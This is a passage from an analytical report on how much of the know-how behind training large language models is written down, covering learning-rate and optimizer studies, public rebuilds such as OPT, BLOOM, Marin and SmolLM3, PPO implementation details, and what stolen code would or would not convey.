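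The rules are not settled either. In *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026) fitted a formula to many small runs. In their formula, the best learning rate is inversely proportional to the amount of text raised to the power 0.35. With 16 times as much text, the rate falls to 38 percent of its old value, compared with 25 percent in the table. The two teams used different schedules, so both may be right about their own setups.

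### How a piece of lore became a rule

The width rule comes from *Tensor Programs V*. The Microsoft researchers wrote that practitioners had always guessed the settings of large models from those of small ones, with hit-or-miss results. They showed why the results varied by widening a simple image classifier from 256 to 8,192 units, which moved the best learning rate by about a factor of ten. Their remedy, muP (maximal update parametrization), scales the starting weights and learning rates differently for each type of layer, so that the best setting stays put as the model widens.

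On the translation model, training diverged when settings were copied the ordinary way from a version a quarter as wide. Settings copied with muP did slightly better than those found by tuning the full model with the same amount of computation. The team also tuned a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters by experimenting on a model 168 times smaller, using 7 percent as much computation as pretraining. The result was comparable to a published model twice the size. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the team had mistakenly used a different form of attention in its own rerun of the original and had trained the new model at higher numerical precision. Still, anyone could now install a free software package to do what had been left to an expert's guess. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, list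 several openly described language models that use variants of muP, and find signs of similar methods in Llama 4 and Grok-2.

Later researchers kept the goal but changed much of the explanation. Several groups had found by trial that muP worked well only with the weight decay adjustment in the table, but nobody had a good explanation. Kosson and colleagues took measurements inside models during training and found that the assumption behind the width rule, that weight changes line up with the inputs and add up, held only briefly at the start. After that, weight decay kept learning consistent across widths. They concluded that muP mostly makes the start of training gentler, and that a longer learning rate warm-up can largely replace it.

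Zhou and colleagues found that their fitted formula beat settings transferred with muP on a model with 12 billion parameters. They also looked for the runaway internal values that muP was supposed to prevent, and found them only after removing a newer component that normalizes the attention calculation. The architecture already included the fix, much as manufacturers built the technician's skill into the PCR machine. *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) reports that, in tests on image models, muP carried over to wider models but not to a much deeper one. Marin, an open project that publishes its language model experiments, judged muP in one line of *Selected Experiment Reports* as "not worth it compared to our heuristic version".

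A rival can read all of these rules for free, but it can't see which ones a particular lab trusts on its own models. The lab could write that down on a page.

### Gains that shrink when the baseline gets the same care

Tuning skill also affects which discoveries look real. A researcher who proposes a new optimizer usually compares it with AdamW. If the new method gets weeks of tuning and AdamW runs with its default settings, part of the measured gain comes from tuning.

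*On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (2019) tested whether published rankings of optimizers held when every optimizer was tuned over a wider range of settings. In one comparison, tuning the learning rate schedule alone brought all the optimizers to the same error rate, within the margin of error.

Marin researchers did the same for language models. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compares ten optimizers with AdamW on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Earlier papers had claimed that such optimizers train 1.4 to 2 times as fast. The team tuned each optimizer one setting at a time, holding the others at their best known values. It kept a change only if the loss fell by more than 0.003, and stopped when no change helped. It then calculated the speedup as the estimated amount of text AdamW would need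 to match the new optimizer's loss, divided by the amount the new optimizer had used.

A better learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model that many of the earlier papers had used as their baseline. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no optimizer was more than about 1.4 times as fast. At 1.2 billion parameters, the speedup was only about 1.1 times, and scores on standard benchmarks no longer improved. From its fitted trend, the team predicted that Muon, the best optimizer in many of the smaller tests, would be slightly behind AdamW at 7 billion parameters. That prediction is an extrapolation, and the Chinese lab Moonshot had chosen a variant of Muon for its far larger model Kimi K2.

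The rankings are also fragile. In *Fantastic Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, a working report for Marin by Wen and colleagues, the optimizer Soap lost its entire lead over a rival when its learning rate was off by a factor of two, although training still looked stable. Wen and colleagues traced another optimizer's reported advantage to software that did not fully shuffle the training data, which changed the best learning rate for AdamW. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov and colleagues ranked two refinements of AdamW above Muon. Wen and colleagues think most of the disagreement between the two studies comes from batch size. Semenov's group apparently used one to eight chips, where small batches make sense, while Wen's group had 128.

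Someone who steals a new optimizer without the settings that go with it may test it, see no gain and drop it. A list of which published improvements still work at scale would be worth stealing, though, because it is short and takes little skill to use.

### Research judgment

Nobody can test every idea at full size, so researchers need the judgment to choose which experiment to run next and when to stop one. This skill comes from practice, but parts of it can be put into words. Godbole and colleagues advise spending most of the time on learning how the problem behaves, and little on chasing the best score. They also recommend that a team adopt a change only on strong evidence, so that it doesn't add a useless complication to the recipe because of a lucky run. But they think no algorithm can yet search the possible configurations efficiently without human guidance, and that the search ranges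 people choose can matter quite a bit.

Deciding when to stop a training run is hard because early results can be misleading. Wen and colleagues found that the loss curves of two optimizers may cross several times late in training. Weight decay makes the loss worse at first and better at the end, so a researcher who stops whichever run is behind at the halfway point will sometimes stop the one that would have finished with the lower loss. Researchers can learn to wait by watching this happen or, now that Marin has published the finding, by reading about it.

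Marin's logs record an earlier stage, when a hunch is only half formed. In an attempt to copy another group's model, the team ran five versions. It lowered the learning rate (lr) after a "very spiky" first run, then changed beta2, which controls how long the optimizer retains information about past errors. The team concluded "beta2=0.95 important!" and "higher lr might not matter?" Few companies would publish the second note, and a thief would find it useful because it identifies a question the team had not settled.

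Practitioners stress the importance of making many attempts. In *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel records a lecture by the engineer Horace He on how to divide a model among many chips. Some ways of dividing it make certain designs awkward to try, which slows research. Patel calls slowing research "the greatest sin you can commit". This fits Rahimi's explanation of LeCun's skill. If judgment grows with the number of experiments a person has seen, a lab with more chips and faster tools trains better researchers as well as better models.

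### Is there a short list of ways to fail?

A rival might need less judgment if training runs fail in only a few ways. Patel compares this possibility to some people's view that old age kills through about five diseases, so curing those five would nearly solve the problem. If training runs also fail in about five ways, a lab that has learned them can expect later runs to go smoothly.

Patel's notes give some support to this idea, because the failures fall into a few families. One is leaking information from later tokens. A model must predict each token from earlier ones, but some methods of sending tokens to specialized parts of a model let later tokens affect how it handles earlier ones, so training uses information that won't exist when people use the model. Patel repeats a rumor that this explains the disappointing Llama 4. Another family is rounding errors. Computers often store numbers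 in 16 bits to save time, and in the usual 16-bit format the next number after 2,048 is 2,050, so a program that counts up by ones gets stuck at 2,048. (Patel's notes give 1,024.) He heard that a mistake of this kind, in the sums that combine results from many chips, slowed the original training of GPT-4.

Some failures do stay fixed once someone finds a solution. The attention component that Zhou and colleagues tested prevents one kind of runaway behavior, and Marin reports that a small extra penalty called Z-loss brought exploding outputs under control late in a run. A newcomer can copy both fixes in a few lines of code.

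The practitioner Patel spoke to nonetheless expected new problems at each new scale, and said that rounding alone can go wrong in many ways. He also warned against adding many improvements without a disciplined process, because each may bring a small bug and the resulting biases add up. In reinforcement learning, for example, slight rounding differences between the software that generates answers and the software that trains on them can distort the training, although users of those answers would never notice the differences.

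This is one unnamed person's opinion, and several of the stories are hearsay. But his view is a better fit than a list of five for the jagged borders that Mlodozeniec and colleagues mapped. There may well be few enough kinds of failure to learn in a week. A rival's engineers could learn from a stolen checklist to look for rounding errors, but they would still have to find the one sum in their own system that was getting stuck.

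## What public rebuilds of language models reveal about missing know-how

A few teams have published both their final training recipe and what went wrong in the runs that produced it. Most started from someone else's recipe, or from one of their own that had worked on a smaller model, so their records show what the starting recipe left out and how much effort it took to find.

### OPT-175B and BLOOM

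OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, in a 2020 paper but kept the model itself private. In late 2021, researchers at Meta trained their own version, OPT-175B, on 992 chips. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) say in *OPT* that they took most of the hyperparameters from the GPT-3 paper, partly to reduce the risk of an unstable training run.

The loss repeatedly diverged, meaning it rose and did not come back down. Each time, the team returned to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), lowered the learning rate and resumed training. It also had to learn which checkpoints were worth returning to. The chips did much of their arithmetic in a 16-bit format in which very small corrections round to zero. To prevent this, the software multiplies the loss by a large scaling factor, and cuts the factor whenever a number becomes too big to store. The team noticed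 that when the loss diverged, this factor also crashed to zero and the last layer's outputs grew sharply. It therefore restarted from checkpoints where the factor was still at least 1 and the outputs later shrank.

The team found other fixes by trial and error. It lowered the gradient clipping limit from 1 to 0.3, which helped early on. It also tried a simpler optimizer, but progress soon stalled. It had earlier dropped parts of a public text collection, partly because they made gradients spike in a test model with 1.3 billion parameters.

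Over two months of training OPT-175B, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts, and engineers replaced more than 100 machines. The web page *OPT-175B* puts the run at 56 to 63 days and estimates that the chips did useful work for only 52 to 59 percent of that time. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* explains that the company released the full 114-page logbook so that other researchers could build on the work. The finished model roughly matched GPT-3 on most tasks when the prompt contained no worked examples, but lagged behind it when the prompt included them.

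Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* describes a similar project, in which a largely volunteer collaboration trained a model with 176 billion parameters on a French government supercomputer. The main run, from March to July 2022, went surprisingly smoothly, but the team had already spent several months on a model with 104 billion parameters that never trained properly.

The main cause was FP16, the same 16-bit format that Meta used. The largest number it can hold is 65,504, so even 256 × 256 (65,536) overflows. Another 16-bit format, BF16, covers the same range as 32-bit numbers but rounds much more coarsely. Rounding errors turned out to matter far less than overflows. Engineers at Nvidia and Microsoft had learned this from their own 530-billion-parameter model and told the BLOOM team. An early warning could have been written in one sentence, but the BLOOM team also needed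 newer chips that could handle BF16.

A second problem with the 104-billion-parameter model was the size of the random numbers that training starts from. According to the engineering handbook *Avoiding, Recovering From and Understanding Instabilities*, the model could not get past its first few thousand steps until the team realized that the software's default spread of 0.02 was much too large. The team replaced it with √(2/(5n)), a formula from an older paper in which n is the width of the model. At a width of 11,600 this gives about 0.006, less than a third of the default. Zhang and colleagues also used 0.006 for OPT-175B, taking it from an example script that came with the same software, so the answer may already have been in the repository.

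Some faults appeared only at full scale. The software froze when the team first ran it on 48 machines. They fixed it with an obscure debugging setting and a change to how the optimizer grouped the parameters. The two months before launch were the hardest part of the project.

The BLOOM team had help working all this out. Microsoft's developers spent many weeks on the project's needs, and Nvidia's developers answered many questions. Hugging Face calls the people who shared their expertise the most important part of the technology behind BLOOM. The laser builders of the 1970s also learned from people who already had a working device.

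### Marin's spikes

Marin published its mistakes in more detail than almost anyone. Its first large model had 8 billion parameters and followed the architecture of Meta's Llama 3. The run was stable, with very few sudden jumps in the loss, but Marin still lists several errors. For the first 2.7 trillion tokens, nobody noticed that the model was encoding token positions with settings from the older Llama 2.

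When the Marin team tried to finish training with a very low learning rate, the loss slowly rose. Resetting the optimizer didn't help, and neither did removing weight decay or stopping at a slightly higher learning rate. The team then tracked the size of the model's components throughout the run and found that the output layer was growing out of control. Adding z-loss, a small penalty on oversized outputs, fixed the problem. The team had left it out at the start to keep things simple.

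The next model had 32 billion parameters. The team kept the 8B model's recipe, scaled the learning rate and used the same dimensions as an existing open model of that size. Training went mostly as expected for roughly the first 70,000 steps, but the loss spiked much more often than before. The team published the loss curve and asked around. By Marin's account, some people said the run was doomed, others hedged, and some whom the team trusted said privately that it was probably fine. The working rule was that a spike is harmless if the loss quickly returns to its earlier trend, and so far it always had.

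The team tried to calm the run without changing the model:

- At step 56,400 it cut the gradient clipping limit from 1 to 0.2, because corrections were normally about 0.2 long and much longer ones often came before a spike.
- At about step 72,200 it began to limit the optimizer's actual changes to the weights, shrinking any that were more than two standard deviations above the recent average. Someone then accidentally switched this off for a few thousand steps.
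- On a tip from the researcher Luca Soldaini, it also made the software skip unusually large changes altogether, as the Olmo software does.

These measures may have softened the spikes but did not stop them. At about step 80,000 the loss jumped and did not return to its previous level.

The team first tried to rescue the run by rebuilding the optimizer's state from the last good checkpoint. Training was stable for a few thousand steps before the spikes returned. It then switched to the Muon optimizer, which had done well in the team's smaller tests. Training looked good for a while, and then the loss began to climb.

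Changing the model itself worked. Attention lets each token in a language model draw on earlier ones. The model computes a query vector for each token and compares it with the key vectors of earlier tokens by taking dot products, so the scores grow with the lengths of the vectors. If the vectors keep growing during training, the scores become extreme, and a small change in the weights can have a large effect on the output. QK-Norm, which Zhou and colleagues tested, rescales the queries and keys before the comparison.

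The Marin team added QK-Norm to the damaged model at step 80,000, kept the existing weights and raised the learning rate again over 1,000 steps. The loss jumped, then recovered to slightly better than before, and the spikes disappeared. The recovery took about 6.5 billion tokens according to Marin's shorter write-up and about 10 billion according to its later retrospective. At 33.6 million tokens per step, that is roughly 200 or 300 steps, which is very quick for a run already 80,000 steps long.

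Marin had known about the cure, QK-Norm. The Olmo team and Google DeepMind had both reported that it gives large models a wide margin against spikes. "We just thought it wasn't a necessary idea, not for us", Marin wrote. Its 8B model and a trial run at 70 billion parameters had both been stable without it. Meta also seems to have trained much larger Llama 3 models without it. Marin suggests that QK-Norm may be unnecessary if other hyperparameters are tuned correctly. If so, Meta had tuned a Llama-style model to be stable in a way that a team couldn't get by copying the architecture.

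Marin also had no small-scale test that was certain to warn it. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2024) reproduced two known instabilities, growing attention scores and drifting outputs, in small models by raising the learning rate. QK-Norm and Z-loss, the fixes Marin eventually used, also worked in the small models. But the paper covered slow divergence, not loss spikes.

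### A bad copy and a bad shuffle

After 160,000 steps, the team lowered the learning rate and mixed in better data for the final phase. This phase took 32,000 steps and 1.07 trillion tokens, and the team had to do it twice.

The first version did well on most tests but scored about 22 points below the weakest comparable model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The training data turned out to contain the test questions, which would normally raise a score. But the standard version of the test puts each calculation in special brackets, and the copy in the training data left them out, so the model assigned the standard version a very low probability. Somebody had already changed the software to drop the file with the test questions, but the run used a copy that the cluster had stored before the change.

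The second fault appeared near step 190,000, when the loss on the training data shifted to a new level while the loss on held-out text stayed the same. The team concluded that the data had changed, not the model. The software ordered the data with the formula p(x) = (ax + b) mod N, where N is the number of blocks of text. This reads every block once and needs almost no memory, but it can shuffle the data very poorly. Suppose N is a million, a is 7, b is 0 and each block holds one sequence. The software reads blocks 0, 7, 14 and so on, so a batch of 8,192 sequences comes from a stretch of about 57,000 neighboring blocks. If similar documents are stored together, the batch is far from a random sample.

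On the second attempt, the team replaced the mathematics data and used a Feistel network, which scrambles the numbers much more thoroughly and still needs no stored list. The held-out loss improved, and the score on a programming test rose from 29 to 43 percent. The rerun was equivalent to a sixth of all the training that went into the final model. Marin acknowledges that others, including the Olmo team, had already written that good shuffling is important.

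### SmolLM3's hidden seed

Hugging Face had trained several models before SmolLM3, but the main run still failed in ways that none of the ablations had shown. Training on 384 chips slowed sharply within hours of launch. Other teams had nearly filled the storage system, so it was moving parts of the 24-terabyte dataset elsewhere. The team copied the data onto every machine and kept a spare machine ready with the data loaded.

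The slowdowns continued, and the team reproduced them on a single machine, which ruled out a broken chip or network. The only remaining difference from the ablations was the planned number of steps. The data-loading software was building an index that grew with that number, so a short test run had barely shown the problem. The team switched to the data-loading software from its previous model.

The loss curve was now noisier, which reminded the team of a shuffling bug it had tracked down years earlier. It quickly found that the replacement software read long documents straight through, so a single bad file could fill a batch. Reshuffling the data took about an hour. Someone who had never seen the earlier bug might have taken much longer to find this one.

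The last fault wasted the most training. The relaunched run looked fine for two days, but at around 1 trillion tokens the new model scored worse on tests than its predecessor had at the same stage, although it was nearly twice the size. The team suspected the code that splits the model across two chips, the one part it had never checked, and trained a smaller model with and without the split to compare. Both chips had been using the same random seed for their halves of the starting weights, so the halves were correlated. The team found the bug within a day of noticing the poor scores, gave each chip its own seed, and started again, discarding training equal to about 9 percent of the planned run.

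*Reversible Foundations* (Shravan, 2026) describes how Shravan's small team in Bengaluru enlarged a model in stages to 120 billion parameters, using one eight-chip machine. Many labs enlarge trained models like this, but Shravan argues that they rarely publish how they do it. One technique that worked below 1 billion parameters made the 120-billion-parameter model diverge. The paper also describes several silent failures, in which a model looks fine and passes every quick check. One such bug left no sign in the loss curve, and the team caught it because it had saved test scores from the middle of an earlier run, which most published recipes do not include. Some of the findings rest on training records that the team never saved permanently, so even a team determined to write everything down lost some information.

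### Rebuilding DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025, four months after OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, the Chinese company DeepSeek published DeepSeek-R1 and a paper about it. DeepSeek had trained the model by reinforcement learning, using a program to check its answers.

*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) surveys about 20 attempts to reproduce R1's results. DeepSeek had released its models, but not its training data or the configurations of its training stages. It also gave no hyperparameters for the smaller models it had trained on 800,000 examples, mostly R1's worked answers.

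Some groups made up for what was missing by generating worked answers with R1 and training smaller models on them. One group's 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.7 percent on the 2024 AIME, a high-school mathematics contest, compared with 72.6 percent for DeepSeek's own model of that size. The missing hyperparameters were easy to replace, and Zhang and colleagues could list common values after a few months. Others tried to repeat the reinforcement learning, which was harder.

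In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues retested many of these models under the same conditions. The contest has only 30 questions, so each correct answer is worth 3.3 points, and changing only the random seed could change the number of correct answers by several. They therefore averaged ten runs per model.

| Rebuild | Method | Starting model | AIME 2024, before and after | AIME 2025, before and after |
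|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning | DeepSeek's 1.5B model | 28.7 → 37.0 | 22.3 → 30.3 |
| OpenRS (third version) | Reinforcement learning | DeepSeek's 1.5B model | 28.7 → 29.7 | 22.3 → 24.7 |
| STILL-3 | Reinforcement learning | DeepSeek's 1.5B model | 28.7 → 34.7 | 22.3 → 24.0 |
| Light-R1 | Reinforcement learning | DeepSeek's 7B model | 52.3 → 53.0 | 39.0 → 41.0 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5 7B, base | 3.3 → 19.7 | 0.0 → 15.7 |
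| OpenThinker | Training on R1's worked answers | Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 12.3 → 30.5 | 7.3 → 26.0 |

Individual runs typically differed from these averages by about 5 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant gain for OpenRS, STILL-3 or Light-R1. Of the models that started from DeepSeek's 1.5B model, only DeepScaleR improved robustly across the tests. Open-Reasoner-Zero was the only reinforcement learning rebuild that consistently beat the instruction-tuned version of its starting model. Training on worked answers helped reliably, but Hochlehnert and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet published a reliable recipe for reinforcement learning that works at scale.

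The rebuilders worked with much smaller models than DeepSeek, so their weak results don't prove that DeepSeek was holding back a trick. Starting from a model that had already learned from R1 also left less room for improvement. The success of the other approach is easier to explain, because anyone who could run R1 could use it to generate the kind of training data that DeepSeek had kept private, and so had little need for the missing parts of the recipe.

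### Eleven episodes, sorted

The table sorts these episodes by the kind of knowledge that solved the problem. "Written elsewhere" means the answer was already in a publication or public code. "Writable" means Collins's relational tacit knowledge, which someone could have written down for the team but hadn't.

| Episode | What the fix took | Kind | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT: diverging loss | Choosing the restart point and the new learning rate | Practiced judgment | Repeated restarts in a two-month run |
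| OPT: failing machines | Engineers on call to find and replace bad machines | Team knowledge | At least 35 manual restarts; chips idle or repeating work over 40 percent of the time |
| BLOOM: number format | A warning against FP16, and newer chips | Writable | Several months |
| BLOOM: starting weights | A formula for their size | Written elsewhere | Runs stuck in the first few thousand steps |
| Marin 8B: creeping loss | Z-loss | Written elsewhere | Failed side runs, the first about 100 billion tokens |
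| Marin 32B: spikes | QK-Norm | Written elsewhere | Weeks of work, little lost computation |
| Marin 32B: test questions in the data | Checking an old stored copy | Writable | Part of a rerun of 1.07 trillion tokens |
| Marin 32B: weak shuffle | A better shuffling method | Written elsewhere | Part of the same rerun |
| SmolLM3: noisy loss | Recognizing an old bug | Practiced judgment | About an hour of reshuffling |
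| SmolLM3: shared seed | A small change to the code | Writable | 1 trillion tokens, about two days |
| DeepSeek-R1 rebuilds | Training data and settings | Writable (withheld) | Months of work by about 20 projects |

In eight of the eleven episodes, including most of the expensive ones, the answer was already in print or would have fit on a page. This supports Cowan and colleagues' argument that most seemingly tacit knowledge is just knowledge nobody has bothered to write down. But several rows could be classified differently. The Marin team had read about QK-Norm and had only failed to judge that it applied to their own model, much as a reader of the Moscow group's book could know about the grease but not how much it mattered. If the spikes count as a failure of judgment, practiced judgment accounts for three episodes.

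The sample is also biased toward answers that people can write down. Public teams trail the frontier, so somebody has usually met their problems before and may have published the solution. The first lab to train at a new scale can't look up the answer. The public teams also had help that a thief might not get. Nvidia and Microsoft engineers advised the BLOOM team. The Marin team thanks six people by name for advice on its spikes, including Alec Radford, the lead author of OpenAI's first GPT papers, and also thanks many others who helped privately.

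Logbooks record problems, so they often miss the good judgment that prevents them. An engineer who picks a sensible learning rate on the first day, for example, has no problem to record. Teams that never got a model to work rarely publish a retrospective, so the public record probably lacks the cases in which missing know-how made a project fail.

Unlike a thief, none of these teams had another lab's internal files. Someone who copied Hugging Face's code after the fix would never run into the shared seed. Copying Marin's current files would give them QK-Norm, Z-loss and the better shuffle as defaults, even if they didn't understand why those settings were there.

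## Code and internal tools as carriers of know-how

Code can pass a fix on to people who never hear about the fault, as with SmolLM3's shared seed. Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research center, trains a family of language models called AuroraGPT on a supercomputer with Intel chips. *Production Pre-Training at Scale* (Foreman, Nichols and colleagues, 2026) describes a run whose loss looked reasonable for more than 17,000 steps, while the model's score on a set of school science questions stayed near 27 percent, close to guessing.

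The software kept the main copy of the weights in BF16, a coarse 16-bit format. One group of weights starts at exactly 1, and the next number above 1 in BF16 is about 1.008. The optimizer changed these weights by only about 0.000016 per step, so every result rounded back to 1. Most other weights start much nearer zero, where the format is finer, and they trained normally. The team changed one default, so the software now keeps the main copy in 32 bits. A model with 20 billion parameters had been stuck at 27 percent for 2,500 steps, and its replacement reached 44 percent by step 800.

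Experience of this kind collects in several parts of a codebase.

| Part of the code | Example | What had gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Default value | Argonne's 32-bit main copy of the weights | Some weights never changed |
| Clipping threshold | Marin's cut in the gradient limit from 1 to 0.2 | Loss spikes |
| Check | Argonne's 50-step test after each software update | Updates could silently change the results |
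| Data filter | Marin's removal of a file of test questions | A distorted mathematics score |
| Evaluation harness (software that runs standard tests) | Argonne's science questions | The loss curve hid a fault |
| Launch script | Argonne's request for spare machines | One bad machine stopped the whole job |

### The details behind PPO

The clearest experiments on how much such details matter come from reinforcement learning on simulated robots, before most of the field turned to language models. Training adjusts a policy, the network that chooses the robot's actions, and too large a change can ruin it. An older method, TRPO (trust region policy optimization), prevents this by keeping each new policy close to the old one, which requires a lot of computation at every step.

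PPO (proximal policy optimization), which OpenAI researchers published in 2017, replaced the calculation in TRPO (trust region policy optimization) with a simple rule. Let ρ be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and let A be how much better than expected the action turned out. PPO maximizes the average of min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A), where "clip" keeps ρ between 1−ε and 1+ε. If ε is 0.2, the objective stops rising once a better-than-expected action is 1.2 times as likely as before. PPO scored better than TRPO, and researchers widely credited the clipping.

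In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues compared the PPO paper with OpenAI's code and found nine additions in the code that the paper left out or barely described. These included rescaling rewards, normalizing the robot's observations, starting different layers with weights of different sizes and lowering the learning rate during training. They then trained PPO without the additions and TRPO with them. Each figure below is the average reward of at least 80 trained agents.

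| Method | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with the code details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO without the code details | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO as OpenAI coded it | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |

On Hopper, a one-legged robot, OpenAI's PPO beat plain TRPO by 470 points. Changing only the algorithm gave 99 of those points, and implementation details in PPO's code gave the other 371. The details account for about 60 percent of the gain on Humanoid and all of it on Walker2d, where PPO without them did slightly worse than TRPO. PPO with the details but without clipping did at least as well as PPO with clipping but without the details.

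Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best combination of details for TRPO and gave it one extra detail, so its lead on Humanoid may partly reflect more tuning. They also tested every combination of only four of the nine details because they lacked the computing power to test more. But the comparison between the two versions of PPO doesn't depend on TRPO's tuning, and it shows that someone who had only the PPO paper would have missed much of what made the method work.

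### Useful habits and useless ones

For *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) built one program with more than 50 of these choices as options and trained over 250,000 agents. Starting with much smaller weights in the policy's last layer raised performance on Humanoid by 66 percent, although published papers rarely mention this choice. Another of the nine additions in OpenAI's code, a limit on how far the network's predictions of future reward could move, made performance worse at every setting they tried. Someone who stole the code would get both but could not tell from the code which one helped.

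Sometimes a thief would also need to know which version of the code to take. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) links each detail to its line of code. One is a small constant in the optimizer that the PPO paper doesn't mention and that users couldn't change through the code's settings. OpenAI's own revisions to the code also changed the results. On the video game Breakout, the PPO paper reported a score of about 275, the benchmark for a 2018 version of the code gave 114, and the last version scored 409 when the bloggers ran it.

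The problem seen in these robot experiments also arose when researchers applied PPO to language models. OpenAI had used PPO to train a model to write summaries that people preferred. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt that work and listed more than 20 details that mattered. For instance, programmers often use the same marker for the end of a text and for the filler that pads short texts to a standard length. The training software ignores filler, so it ignores the end marker too, and the model never learns to stop writing.

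Huang and colleagues also found a mistake in OpenAI's paper. The paper gave the spread of one layer's starting weights as 1/(d+1), where d is the layer's width, but the code used 1/√(d+1). At a width of 4,096, someone following the paper would start with weights about 64 times too small. Using the list, Huang and colleagues trained with a single learning rate throughout, without searching for the best value, and their larger models beat the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released. Even so, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), popular open-source tools for this kind of training still differ widely in their details.

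### Naur: a program dies with its team

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur would not have expected copied code to pass on all the know-how behind it. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding, which he called their theory of the program, and that the code and documents are secondary. He took the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory in this sense can do a thing well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

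Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions for a computer. Group A wrote a good one, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. Group A gave them the full code with notes, written discussions of the design and personal advice. Several of group B's proposed extensions still ignored features of the design that the documents discussed at length. Group A saw the problem immediately and suggested simpler extensions that fitted. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without that advice. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made that structure useless.

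According to Naur, programmers who have the theory of a program can explain how each part relates to the task in the outside world, why each part is the way it is, and how best to change the program when the task changes. The documents don't enable a newcomer to do any of this. Naur considered a program dead once its team breaks up, even if it keeps running and giving useful results. He called reviving a program from its documents alone "strictly impossible" and advised new teams to start again instead.

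He based this on two cases from his own or acquaintances' experience, and he qualified "impossible" by adding that revival is costly and may produce a different theory from the original. A thief whose version works would have little reason to care about that difference. Outsiders have also copied the behavior of OpenAI's PPO closely. Two public libraries whose programmers matched its details score 398 and 402 on Breakout, against 409 for the official code. However, PPO is small, and matching a program is easier than extending it. "The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization" even reproduces one step that it considers wrong, in order to get the same results.

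If Naur is right, stealing a lab's code helps a thief use the current version more than it helps them develop the next one. This leaves open whether AI agents can now rebuild a program's theory by reading its code.

### What the code leaves out

Naur's second ability, explaining why each part was made that way, is the easiest to lose. Someone reading the settings of Marin's 32-billion-parameter run would see the clipping limit of 0.2 but not that it had failed to stop the spikes. A programmer short of memory might change Argonne's 32-bit default back to BF16, which would save about 10 gigabytes on a 20-billion-parameter model but freeze the weights again. A one-line comment explaining the default would prevent this.

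Code also shows only the option the team chose, unless it keeps logs of the others. Argonne's settings for its 2-billion-parameter reference model specify the SophiaG optimizer. The team had compared it with four others on batches of 6,144 sequences, and only SophiaG kept the loss low and the gradients under control. But in *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, Foreman (2026) reports a short test with batches of 48 in which SophiaG came last of four optimizers, with a loss of 4.72 compared with 3.80 for AdamW.

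The right setting depended on the hardware. Argonne's scheduling rules favor jobs that fill a large part of the machine, and spreading a model over so many chips leads to very large batches. A thief with fewer chips wouldn't need to handle such large batches, and copying the setting would make their model worse.

The setting also failed at a larger size at Argonne. On a model with 80 billion parameters, SophiaG failed at step 14, AdamW at step 9 and a third optimizer at step 5. The SophiaG attempt used about 6,100 node-hours (a node-hour is one machine running for one hour). Foreman attributes the failures to BF16 at that model's width, not poor tuning, and recommends a long warm-up and gradient clipping.

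Foreman and colleagues separate the lessons that carry over to other systems from those that don't. Exact-match tests, regular test scores, spare machines and scripts that detect the hardware they run on work across sites and chip makers. Decisions about compiling the code, saving memory and tuning communication between chips have to be reworked for each combination of model, hardware and software version.

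### The cost of keeping a copy

Argonne has twice forked, or copied and modified, someone else's training software. The laboratory began with a fork of Megatron-DeepSpeed, then the only software that could train large models on Intel chips with the features it needed. By early 2026, maintaining that fork took more work than switching would, so the team moved to a fork of torchtitan, a newer public system. After training on the same number of tokens, the old and new versions had losses that differed by about 0.02, which is within the normal variation between runs.

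The new fork needs constant work because the public version changes quickly. Foreman counted 46 updates in seven weeks, any of which could change the random numbers and therefore the results. After each update, the team runs 50 training steps under fixed conditions. If the loss, gradient size or peak memory use differs at all from the earlier values, the team looks for the change that caused the difference.

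One update made the software report a loss of 1.07 at the first training step. An untrained model spreads its guesses about evenly over the 256,128 tokens in its vocabulary, so the loss should have been about ln 256,128, or 12.45. The software had skipped a sum across groups of chips and was reporting a twelfth of the true value. The training itself was correct, so the curve would have looked plausible to anyone without an earlier number to compare it with.

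A stolen codebase is also a fork, but the thief can't get the lab's later fixes without stealing again. They can use the copy unchanged as long as their chips and other software stay the same. If their chips differ from the lab's, they have to do much of the same work as Argonne, without the public discussions and help that Argonne has.

### Tools that anyone can run

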